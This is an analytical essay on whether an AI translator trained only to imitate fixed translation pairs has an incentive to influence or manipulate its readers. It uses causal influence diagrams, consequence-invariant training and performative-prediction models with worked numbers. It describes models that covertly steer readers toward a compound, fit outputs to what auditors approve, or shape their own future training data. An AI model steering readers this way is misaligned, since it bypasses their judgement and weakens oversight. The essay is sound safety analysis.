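# Whether a model trained only to imitate translation pairs has any incentive to influence its readers

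## Interface models, translation pairs and the argument to be tested

An interface model, or translator, is a machine-learning model that turns the output of another AI system, the solver, into text that people can read. The solver works on formal or scientific problems. Its developers train it on material such as proofs, simulations and measurements and keep it free of models of people, so nobody can read its output directly. The interface model learns from translation pairs, each of which consists of a piece of solver output and the readable text that a demonstrator, human or machine, wrote for it.

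One argument for this arrangement is that if the translator learns only to copy a fixed set of pairs, no reader's reaction enters its training, so the training gives it no incentive to manipulate anyone. This argument skips several steps, and whether it holds matters because the translator is the only part of the arrangement whose words reach people.

### Why developers would keep people out of the solver

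The case for such a solver goes back to the post *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about AI designs that contain models of human preferences, approval or thinking. Their main concern is auditing. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan, because the system could not have aimed for the inspectors' approval. A system with such a model may have fitted its plan partly to what inspectors like, which makes the inspection a less independent test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers, whose score becomes a worse measure of how well they understand the subject as it rises.

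They also worry about ordinary bugs. A faulty system can do more damage if it has a good psychological model of the people around it, because it can use that model to predict their mistakes and oversights. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a system with accurate models of people needs little alteration to use those models against them.

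Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a proposal called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting the inside of a network) to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger still thinks the best possible STEM AIs would, in the limit, likely have goals that put them in conflict with humans, but he hopes the absence of human models makes it easier to stop such goals from forming.

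Building systems without human models has considerable drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves concede that it is unclear how to use such a system well, since someone must first turn human purposes into problems that don't mention humans. They add that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. Hubinger sees room for enormous benefits in fields such as protein folding, but says that STEM AI cannot help align later AI systems, because that work requires thinking about people. Critics of the approach also object that it limits oversight. When people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, their feedback teaches the system about them, so a developer who wants to keep it ignorant of humans gives up much of that supervision.

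*The Legibility Problem*, an essay from Asimov Press, warns that the results of AI-generated science may be hard to read because they may use concepts that do not map onto human ones. The post *Alignment as Translation* gives a reason to expect this. A precise model of the world, built from cells and molecules, need not contain anything that corresponds to "tree" or "human", so someone or something has to translate it before it is useful.

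A translator still has to know something about people, though. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) dealt with an early version of the task, putting into natural language the messages that artificial agents learn to exchange. For that direction of translation, the researchers had to build a "model human listener", which estimated what situation a sentence describes. It matched real people's judgements 83% of the time on a task about colours and 77% on tasks about birds and driving. An interface model that writes fluent prose for scientists would need to know far more about its audience. Splitting the system therefore moves the model of humans into the component that addresses readers, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry now applies to that component. According to the no-incentive argument, the translator may have the knowledge needed to manipulate someone, but nothing in its training rewards using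 it.

### How supervised imitation works

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a solver reports a new compound with a desirable but uncertain property. Demonstrators have written up many such reports. In 70% of cases they wrote a plain text, which states the property and the uncertainty. In the other 30% they wrote a promotional text, which emphasizes the promise and mentions the doubt only briefly. Of the people who read a plain text, 40% adopt the compound, compared with 70% of those who read a promotional one.

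The developers put these write-ups into a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the solver's report and y the recorded text. The list is complete before training starts. Given a source x, the model assigns a probability to every possible text, one word or word fragment at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Supervised imitation adjusts the model so that the recorded texts become probable. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

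L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, which number in the billions for a large network. The loss on a single pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded text. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

In each update step, the training program computes the loss on a pair or a small batch of pairs. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

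Consider a simplified model with a single parameter z, the log-odds of writing the promotional text, and let p be the corresponding probability. Before training, z is 0 and p is 0.5. For a pair with a plain text, the slope of the loss with respect to z is p, so a first training step with learning rate 0.1 lowers z to −0.05 and p to about 0.488. For a pair with a promotional text, the slope is p − 1, which is negative, so a step raises z. Averaged over the list, in which 70% of the texts are plain and 30% promotional, the slope is 0.7p + 0.3(p − 1) = p − 0.3. This is zero when p is 0.3, so training settles where the model promotes as often as the demonstrators did.

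That calculation does not use the adoption rates of 40% and 70%. A model that wrote promotional texts 99% of the time would lead nearly 70% of readers to adopt the compound, compared with 49% for the faithful imitator. But its average loss would be 3.23, far worse than the imitator's 0.61.

In training on readers' ratings, by contrast, the model writes a text, a reader scores it, and the update makes the kinds of text that score highly more probable. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of such training, explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them.

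### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the widest of these terms and covers any change the text causes in what readers believe or do. A translator without influence would be useless, since people read translations to learn something. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the narrower terms by what the person being influenced knows and accepts. Influence is persuasion if people are aware of it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if they are aware of it but do not assent. Manipulation, on this view, probably requires that they be unaware of it.

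The same paper describes manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives during training.
- **Intent.** A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The definition makes no claim about a machine's inner life, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.
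- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** Nobody can draw this line without a value judgement. Making organ donation the default, for example, works through people's inertia, and many would still call it beneficial.

Other works define manipulation more narrowly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. Under that definition, a translator with no objective of its own could not manipulate anyone, whatever its readers came to believe, so the argument would succeed by definition alone. Requiring intent has much the same effect, unless one looks for the intent somewhere other than the translator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests looking at the designers'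 aims and the system's foreseeable impact, among other places. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire.

For assessing whether readers are safe, the useful definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misleading their judgement, whether or not anyone intends it. The promotional write-up of the compound can meet this definition even if every sentence in it is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Readers also do not expect advocacy in a translation, so they can miss a promotional slant even if nobody planned to hide it.

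A model's incentives are a fact about its training, whereas the safety of its readers is a different kind of fact. An argument that starts from the training loss and concludes that readers are safe has to connect the two.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs these:

1. A training method gives an incentive to influence readers only if influencing them would improve the score that the training optimises.
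2. When the pairs are fixed, influencing readers cannot improve that score.
3. The pairs, and the choice of the final model, stay independent of how readers react.
4. A model whose training gave it no incentive to persuade does not persuade.
5. The model treats its readers as it treated the pairs.

AI safety researchers make similar arguments. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a design centred on a model called the Predictor, which estimates how probable statements are. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, and the paper concludes that the design removes incentives to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues, who describe the design most fully, call such training consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal in it rewards, ranks or selects a model for the effects of deploying its answers. They are not as confident about plain imitation of human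 writing, which they think plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. Their data pipeline therefore records most texts as claims that somebody made, and the Predictor has to explain those claims instead of continuing them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) take a more favorable view of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans could threaten extinction, and explain why they think each fails. But their thesis is only about extinction, so it could be right even if a translation model nudged thousands of chemists toward a doubtful compound.

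Premises 1 and 2 are well founded. Premise 1 defines "incentive", and causal diagrams can make the definition exact. Premise 2 follows from the formula for the loss. If the adoption rate after promotional texts rose from 70% to 95%, the loss of every possible model would not change.

Premise 3 concerns what developers do, and they can violate it without changing the loss. For example, a company might train ten translators on identical pairs, try them on customers and keep the one that sold the most compound. Readers' reactions would then determine which model was kept, even though they were never used in an update step. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the Predictor by letting developers choose between saved versions of the model only by measurements on the fixed data. They do allow consequences that people observe after release to be added to the dataset for a later training run,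 and a translator's developers would have to ask how such an addition affects the independence that premise 3 requires.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful step. Carroll and colleagues state that manipulation can occur without an incentive, and that the simplest way for it to arise in a language model is through imitation of manipulative text in the training data. The translator in the example has no incentive to promote anything, but it still writes promotional texts 30% of the time because its demonstrators did. A defender can fairly say that the fault lies with the demonstrators, but the readers have still adopted the compound.

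The phrase "as it treated the pairs" in premise 5 needs interpretation, because the pairs contain reports and write-ups but no readers. The natural reading is that the model keeps producing the kind of text a demonstrator would have produced, whoever is reading and whatever the solver has found. Low loss on the list does not guarantee this, because two models can give the recorded texts exactly the same probabilities and still differ on a report unlike any in the list, or on a request that mentions who the reader is. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems pursued different goals in unfamiliar settings even after training to perfect accuracy in familiar ones. A defender of the argument therefore needs a further reason to expect the model to keep copying demonstrators on inputs outside the list.

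## What it means for training to give an incentive

The combined claim of premises 1 and 2 is that training on fixed pairs gives a translator no incentive to influence its readers, because nothing a reader does can improve the score. This is nearly true by definition, but researchers define "incentive" in more than one way, and the claim needs a correction under one common definition.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

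Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts its users better, or because it drives away users who are hard to predict. Such changes to the data are not always bad. A collision warning also changes its own data when drivers heed it and avoid the predicted crash.

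To say when a system will exploit such an effect, Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance, and otherwise absent.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
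- It is **pursued** if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

An incentive can exist but stay hidden during training. Any supervised learner would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but it never learns to do so because developers keep the test out of training. A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that training does reveal. For example, a recommender might score better by driving away certain users, but this may be too hard for it to learn.

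Supervised learning usually assumes that examples come independently from a distribution that the model's outputs don't change. Under that assumption, Krueger and colleagues class the incentive to shift the data as absent. A completed list of translation pairs fits this assumption, because the model's output cannot alter what a demonstrator has already written. An absent incentive gives more assurance than a hidden one, which developers can reveal by changing the training algorithm without changing how the model is scored, as happened in the paper's experiments.

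Whether the incentive is absent depends on what counts as performance. If the developers care only about loss on the completed list, it is absent. But suppose they really want the translator to match the write-ups that demonstrators will produce next year, after a year of reading its output. A translator that made the demonstrators' writing more uniform would then do better, so an incentive to influence them is present, and training on the old list only hides it. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to hide such incentives, and a potentially brittle one if developers do not understand what keeps them hidden.

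They also warn that a behaviour may still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed or hidden. A system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system that has neither incentive, because good arguments and evidence ought to change people's minds. Similarly, training the translator on fixed pairs gives it no incentive to push a chemist toward a compound or to protect the chemist's judgement. It also gives the translator no direct incentive to make the chemist understand the solver's report, so if the translations are clear, that is because the demonstrators wrote clearly.

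The correction concerns what the incentive is for. In the example of the new compound, 30% of the demonstrators' texts were promotional, and the loss is lowest for a model that promotes equally often. A model that never did so would give those texts a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite. So if a model has an incentive to do anything that improves its score, the translator has an incentive to write promotional texts 30% of the time. It still has no incentive to get the compound adopted. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore best read as claims about the reader's reaction, and a different formalism suits that reading better.

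### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem using circles, squares and diamonds for variables and arrows for causal influence. The arrows never form a loop. One kind of variable is the decision, another is the utility, which the decision-maker tries to maximize, and the rest are facts about the world. Arrows into the decision instead show what information is available when the decision-maker chooses.

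*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which things a machine-learning system would gain from influencing. For a translation model, the decision is the text it produces for a given source, and the utility is the negative of the loss. Calling the text a decision does not imply that the model deliberates.

The relevant concept is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over something if the agent's decision can affect it and it in turn affects the agent's goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates these two conditions with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the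 students also affects the results, but the lecturer can do nothing about it. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper meet neither condition.

The formal definition asks a hypothetical question. Let U be the utility and X the variable of interest, and suppose the system behaves optimally. Now let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision stays in force everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such change alters the expected utility:

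E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the system knew when it decided. The hypothetical change isolates whatever effect the decision has on utility through X.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to X and on from X to the utility. Without such a path, no choice of probabilities or payoffs can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some choices produce it, so one has to check the actual probabilities and payoffs to know whether the incentive exists in a given case.

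The definition excludes side effects. There is no incentive on X if X does not affect the utility, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way. Under this definition, the translator's effect on its readers is a side effect.

### The diagram for translation pairs

For the training described so far, the diagram has five variables, which are the source, the recorded text, the model's text, the loss and the reader's reaction. These are its arrows:

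- source → recorded text, because the demonstrator wrote the text after seeing the solver's report
- source → model's text, because the model receives the report as input
- recorded text → loss, and model's text → loss, because the loss compares the two
- model's text → reader's reaction, because people read what the translator writes

The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the recorded text, while the reader sees one text sampled from the model's probabilities. Treating both as "the model's text" doesn't affect the argument here.

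In the diagram, a path leads from the model's text to the reader's reaction, but no arrow leads from that reaction to anything else. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the reader, and premise 2 holds. It would still hold if readers were extremely suggestible or the translator knew a great deal about psychology, because neither fact would add an arrow from the reader's reaction.

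Control over the recorded texts could lower the translator's loss. In the example, even the best possible translator has a loss of 0.61, because nobody can tell from the report alone whether a demonstrator will promote the compound. If every demonstrator had written plainly, the best possible loss would be 0. The translator has no incentive to influence the recorded texts only because the list was complete before training began, so no arrow leads to them from the model's text. If later write-ups respond to what readers learned from the translator, an arrow runs from the reader's reaction to the recorded text, which creates a path from the model's text through the reader to the loss.

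The analysis therefore depends heavily on a correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their method requires knowing how the variables cause one another, but they add that in AI systems these relationships often follow from the designers' own choices. For a translator, the relevant facts include when the list closed, who wrote the texts and what the developers used to compute the score. An auditor could check these from records without understanding the network.

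### What a reader's rating changes

Now suppose the developers ask readers to react and use the reaction as the score. In the simplest version, a text gets 1 point if its reader adopts the compound and 0 otherwise. In the diagram, the utility is now this score, and a new arrow from the reader's reaction extends the path from the model's text through the reader to the utility. This is a feedback loop through the reader, meaning a causal path from the model's text, through what a reader does, back to the score or data that shapes the model.

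The path makes an incentive possible, and the incentive exists because the adoption rate is 40% with plain text and 70% with promotional text. The best text under the new score is promotional and earns 0.7 points on average. If the reader reacted to it as they would have to a plain text, the average would fall to 0.4. This difference meets the definition of an incentive. If both kinds of text led to the same adoption rate, the path would exist without the incentive.

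With p again standing for the probability of a promotional text, the expected adoption rate is

0.4(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.4 + 0.3p

This rises with p, so the best value is p = 1, where every text is promotional and 70% of readers adopt the compound. Imitation is best at p = 0.3, where 49% adopt it.

If both methods start at p = 0.5 with the learning rate of 0.1, the average first update lowers p to about 0.495 under imitation and raises it to about 0.502 under training on adoption. Training on adoption raises p on average because the slope of the adoption rate with respect to the log-odds, 0.3p(1 − p), is always positive. A developer who took the finished imitator and continued training it on adoption would therefore immediately push p above 30%.

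The difference is clearest when readers change. In the table, the adoption rate after plain texts stays at 40%, while the rate after promotional texts varies.

| Adoption after a promotional text | Best share of promotional texts under imitation | Resulting adoption | Best share under training on adoption | Resulting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 49% | 100% | 70% |
| 95% | 30% | 56.5% | 100% | 95% |
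| 20% | 30% | 34% | 0% | 40% |

In the last row, readers have grown wary of promotion. Training on adoption eliminates promotion, while the imitator keeps it at 30% and wins fewer readers than plain texts would. Readers' reactions do not affect the imitator's optimum, so it learns neither what persuades them nor what puts them off.

If the developers combine the two scores by minimising the imitation loss minus the adoption rate, the result is intermediate. The best share of promotional texts is about 37%, and about 51% of readers adopt. So a translator that learns mostly from pairs can still have some incentive to influence readers.

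Ratings are not a mistake in general. Readers can also report whether they understood a text, and a score based on accurate understanding would give the translator an incentive to inform them, which fixed pairs do not provide. The path criterion does not distinguish this score from other ratings, because in both cases a path runs through the reader. Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

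The criterion can also miss problems, as in an example from Everitt and colleagues. A content recommender might manipulate its users' opinions to get more clicks, so they suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. Changing the real users' opinions then no longer helps. The recommender still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, and the fix works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, before any posts changed their opinions.

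A translator's developers could copy this design by training a fixed model to predict adoption and using its predictions as the score. No path in the diagram would then lead from the real reader to the utility, so the diagram would admit no incentive to control the reader. But the fixed model would predict adoption rates of 40% for plain texts and 70% for promotional ones. Training would again produce only promotional texts, and 70% of real readers would again adopt the compound. The repair fails here because adoption is itself the influence that the developers wanted to avoid rewarding.

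This is a weakness in premise 1. Taken literally, the premise implies that training gives no incentive to influence real readers in this case, because their reactions cannot improve the score. Yet the training still selects the most persuasive text available. To be useful to someone worried about manipulation, the premise must cover both predicted and actual reactions. Training on a fixed list of pairs gives no incentive even under this stricter version, because its loss depends on neither kind of reaction.

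### Acting "as if" the answer had no effect

So far the diagram describes a model whose text someone scores. A deployed translator has readers, but it has no recorded text to match and no loss to lower.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) list machine translation, image recognition and speech synthesis as examples of question-answering systems. The input is the question, the output is the answer, and the label is the correct answer from the training data. In ordinary supervised learning, the answers do not affect the labels. Once such a system is deployed, they write, it keeps acting "as if" its answer does not affect the label, whether or not it does.

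The contrasting case is an online system that predicts stock prices and is scored after people have traded on its predictions. If it predicts that a stock will be worth nothing in a week and traders trust it enough, the company goes bankrupt, the prediction comes true and the system gets full reward. A translator trained on fixed pairs is never scored after people have acted on its output. Its texts may still change how chemists write about compounds, but the claim is that it will keep producing the texts that were best when no such effect existed.

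"As if" is needed because a deployed model's parameters are frozen. The model computes its probabilities from the source in the same way every time and receives no signal about success. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". They keep it because they think that treating the system as if it still optimised its training score is a good way to predict what it does. This applies what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with goals.

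A frozen model certainly cannot learn from its readers until somebody trains it again. The further claim that what it computes is close to what the training score would favour, including on sources it has never seen, is an empirical one. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and that it assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what will help it attain its goals.

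A well-known experiment, described in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), shows how the second claim can fail. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so a prediction based on its training reward would have been wrong. Agents trained with coins in many different places did pursue the coin. CoinRun is a reinforcement-learning case, so it is little evidence of how often translators would go wrong, but the gap between the training score and what the frozen model does is of the same kind.

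Ward and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

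Under this definition, a translator optimised for adoption intends adoption, because it would gain nothing from promotion if plain texts were guaranteed to win as many readers. A translator optimised for the imitation loss does not intend adoption, because the best share of promotional texts would stay at 30% even with that guarantee. Ward and colleagues also prove that a system cannot intend to influence the reader if no path leads through the reader to the utility it optimises, which is the same path criterion that applies to the control incentive.

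For systems whose utility is unknown, they propose fixing the outcome in advance and watching whether the system's behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, and one of their examples involves translation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user, which is hard to believe. The extra sentence probably just made the request look worse.

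The same difficulty would arise with the translator. Suppose the solver's report includes a note that the buyers have already committed to the compound, and the translator then writes plainly instead of promoting it. Under the test, this would be evidence that the earlier promotion aimed at adoption. But demonstrators who were selling something may well have stopped promoting it once the buyers committed, and a good imitator would reproduce that pattern too. Because it imitates people who wanted adoptions, the translator would then act as if it wanted them too. This is compatible with the "as if" of Everitt and colleagues, since their claim is about whether the model exploits effects on the label, not about the purposes of whoever wrote the label.

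### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues ban explicit training signals that favour a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are "realized, predicted, or desired."

The word "predicted" extends the rule to a case that the path criterion missed. Using a fixed model of readers' adoption rates as the score would break the rule because the model predicts consequences, even though no real reader influences training. Developers may still train the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it gave a certain answer, provided they do not prefer one version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause.

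Bengio and colleagues then ask whether the absence of an explicit signal is enough, and they offer a second, mathematical definition based on symmetry. It uses rearrangements of the world's possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every probability under the prior. The prior is the set of beliefs the Predictor's target starts from, before any data is taken into account. A training objective is consequence-invariant if relabelling a Predictor's answers according to any such rearrangement leaves the Predictor's score unchanged.

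Suppose that nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes the prospects of two compounds, A and B. We can relabel the futures by swapping each one in which A sells well with one in which B does. A training score that rewarded sales of A would rate a model that boosts A above the mirror-image model that boosts B. Relabelling changes the score, so this objective violates the definition. The imitation loss gives both models the same score if they assign the same probabilities to the texts already on the list.

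The symmetry has limits, which the paper illustrates with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. The published forecast of an upward step affects how likely that step is. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot use its forecasts to pull the number toward +5 from both sides, because any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5 in the mirrored position. It could still pull the number toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Similarly, exchanging A and B can reveal a preference for one of them but not a tendency to boost every compound alike. Catching that tendency requires other rearrangements, such as shuffling the random events behind individual sales. Bengio and colleagues argue that many such rearrangements exist, but leave open how much protection these give for any particular outcome.

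They require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every model along the way, since a model at the start of training almost certainly makes asymmetric errors. They call even this a strong requirement that is difficult to certify by observing behaviour, and they leave the exact relationship between the ban and the symmetry to future work.

When a translator is trained on fixed pairs, its loss and updates comply with the ban because they depend only on recorded texts. The choice among saved versions also complies if the developers make it by measuring loss on further recorded pairs. The objective has the required symmetry because it concerns only texts that already exist, which the rearrangements don't change. It is less clear whether the whole process has this symmetry. Each update on a recorded pair also changes what the network would write for reports outside the list, and nothing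 in the loss formula ensures that those changes treat equally likely futures alike.

A model's incentives also depend on where its training starts. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not begin as a pretrained language model. A translator's developers would be tempted to start with one because it already writes fluent prose. If an earlier developer had trained that model on people's ratings, those ratings would have shaped the translator before it was trained on any pairs, even though the loss on the pairs would not include them.

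The larger difference is that the Predictor of Bengio and colleagues learns to explain what people wrote, while the translator learns to write as they did. Their safety bound concerns a model trained toward honest probabilities, so it doesn't cover a translator merely because the translator meets the same ban. They claim that the Predictor could in principle also do ordinary next-word prediction, if queried for what a writer would put next. Queried about the demonstrators, it would give a 30% probability of a promotional text, which is accurate. The translator uses the same probabilities to choose what it writes, so in 30% of cases a chemist who wanted to know about the compound receives the promotional text as the translation of the solver's report.

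## Retraining on data that readers have shaped

A translator's developers will probably collect new pairs and retrain it as solvers improve and produce new kinds of report. By then, some of the people who write the new texts may have been reading the translator's output for a year. Premise 3 requires the pairs to stay independent of how readers react. A list of pairs completed before the second run can still break that requirement, because the first translator may have influenced what is on it.

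### Whether translation is performative

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to "performative utterance", a term in the philosophy of language. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built the mathematical framework for such cases and gave the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

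Supervised imitation compares the model's text with what a demonstrator wrote, and demonstrators can change even though what counts as a correct translation does not. If the solver's report attaches a large uncertainty to a compound, a correct translation states that uncertainty, no matter how many people have already read it.

A translator's output can change the pairs used to train later models in several ways. A demonstrator who has read hundreds of its texts may start to emphasize the same things. Developers may also save money by having people correct machine drafts, in which case every sentence the editor leaves alone becomes a target for the next model. If developers collect write-ups from the web, some may be the old translator's output under a person's name. So translation can be performative with respect to its training data even though the right translation of a report stays fixed.

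### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues describe the response to a model with a distribution map, D. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. For a translator, these are the pairs that the next list will contain. Four definitions build on this map:

- **Performative risk** is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where ℓ is the loss and Z is drawn from D(θ).
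- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model does better on the data that this model's deployment produces. Training again on those data returns the same model.
- **Repeated risk minimisation** is the formal name for retraining. The developers deploy a model, collect the data that result, deploy whichever model has the lowest loss on them, and repeat.

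A test of stability compares all models on the same data, while a test of optimality evaluates each model on the data it would bring about.

The example of the new compound shows the difference. The first list was 30% promotional, so the first translator promotes 30% of the time. Suppose that half of the texts on each later list come from editors who pass the translator's drafts unchanged. The other half come from writers who never see a draft and who promote 40% of the time. If the deployed translator promotes with share t, the promotional share of the next list is

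0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5t = 0.20 + 0.5t

Each new translator uses the compound at the same rate as its training list. Starting from 0.30, retraining raises that rate to 0.35, then 0.375, then 0.3875, and it settles at 0.40, where the next list has the same rate as the current translator. At the adoption rates used before, the share of readers who adopt the compound rises from 49% to 52%. None of the training runs used an adoption rate.

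To find the performative optimum, score each text as 1 if it is promotional and 0 if it is plain, and let the loss be the squared difference between this score and t. When a share q of the list is promotional, the expected loss is q(1 − t)² + (1 − q)t², which equals q − 2qt + t². Substituting q = 0.20 + 0.5t leaves

PR(t) = 0.20 + 0.1t

The loss is lowest at t = 0. A translator that never promoted would have a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable point, because its plain drafts would make the next list 80% plain, which is easier to predict than a list split 60 to 40.

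Cross-entropy, the loss used to train translation models, has the same stable point because it is also lowest when the model's share equals the share in the data. Its performative optimum is higher, at about 18%, because never promoting would again make the loss infinite.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

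- **Sensitivity, ε.** This limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting work as probability moved times the distance it travels.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is the least curvature the loss has anywhere as the parameters vary. A high value means the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so a small change in the data cannot shift the minimum far.
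- **Smoothness, β.** This limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the squared-error example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round should at least halve the distance. The distance does halve, from 10 percentage points to 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is dropped. A counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues also applies to writers who react against the translator. Suppose all writers write plainly when the translator promotes at least half the time, and all promote when it promotes less often. With each retraining, the translator then switches between always promoting and never promoting, and no stable point exists.

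Strong convexity is a problem for real translators because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this by assuming that the data respond to the model's predictions, which people see, and not to its parameters. They can then prove that retraining comes close to a stable model while requiring convexity only in the predictions. But their proof also requires a stricter limit on how the data respond and a loss with a bounded slope. The slope of the cross-entropy loss grows without bound as the probability of a recorded text approaches zero, so their theorem doesn't cover a translator without a further restriction.

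Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses cross-entropy directly, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Under these assumptions, retraining reproduces the distribution of the texts on the list. If a fixed fraction of every list comes from a source that the model does not influence, the model converges to that source, however small the fraction. When half of each list is independent, the gap between the model and the source halves each round. When only a tenth is independent, the gap shrinks by 10% a round and takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. The model also converges if developers keep all their old data as they add new texts, but more slowly still. If no text is independent, the idealised model stays where it started.

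Hardt calls the independent part a stable signal and high-quality real data. For a translator, it only reflects what the independent writers do. In the example they promote 40% of the time, so the translator ends up doing the same, and more independent text would only get it there sooner.

The same numbers could also have a less reassuring cause, which is that the translator influences the people who write the new lists. Suppose that all of them have read it. Without it they would promote 20% of the time, but reading it raises their promotional share by half of the translator's own share, t. The promotional share of the next list is again 0.20 + 0.5t, and retraining again settles at 0.40, which is twice the rate at which these writers would have promoted without the translator. An auditor who saw only the sequence of shares could not tell the two cases apart, and would need to know who wrote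 the texts and what they had read.

### Drift and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that a model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. It can fit the data that exist now, which they call learning, or it can move the data to a distribution that is easier to fit, which they call steering. If φ is the model currently deployed, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into two parts:

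PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on the current data, and the bracketed term is the change in its loss after people respond to the model.

Suppose the translator, at its stable point of 40%, were replaced with one that never promotes. On the current list, the loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40, but it would fall to 0.20 once the list had responded. Minimising performative risk would therefore favour the replacement, whereas repeated retraining would not, because it compares losses only on the current list.

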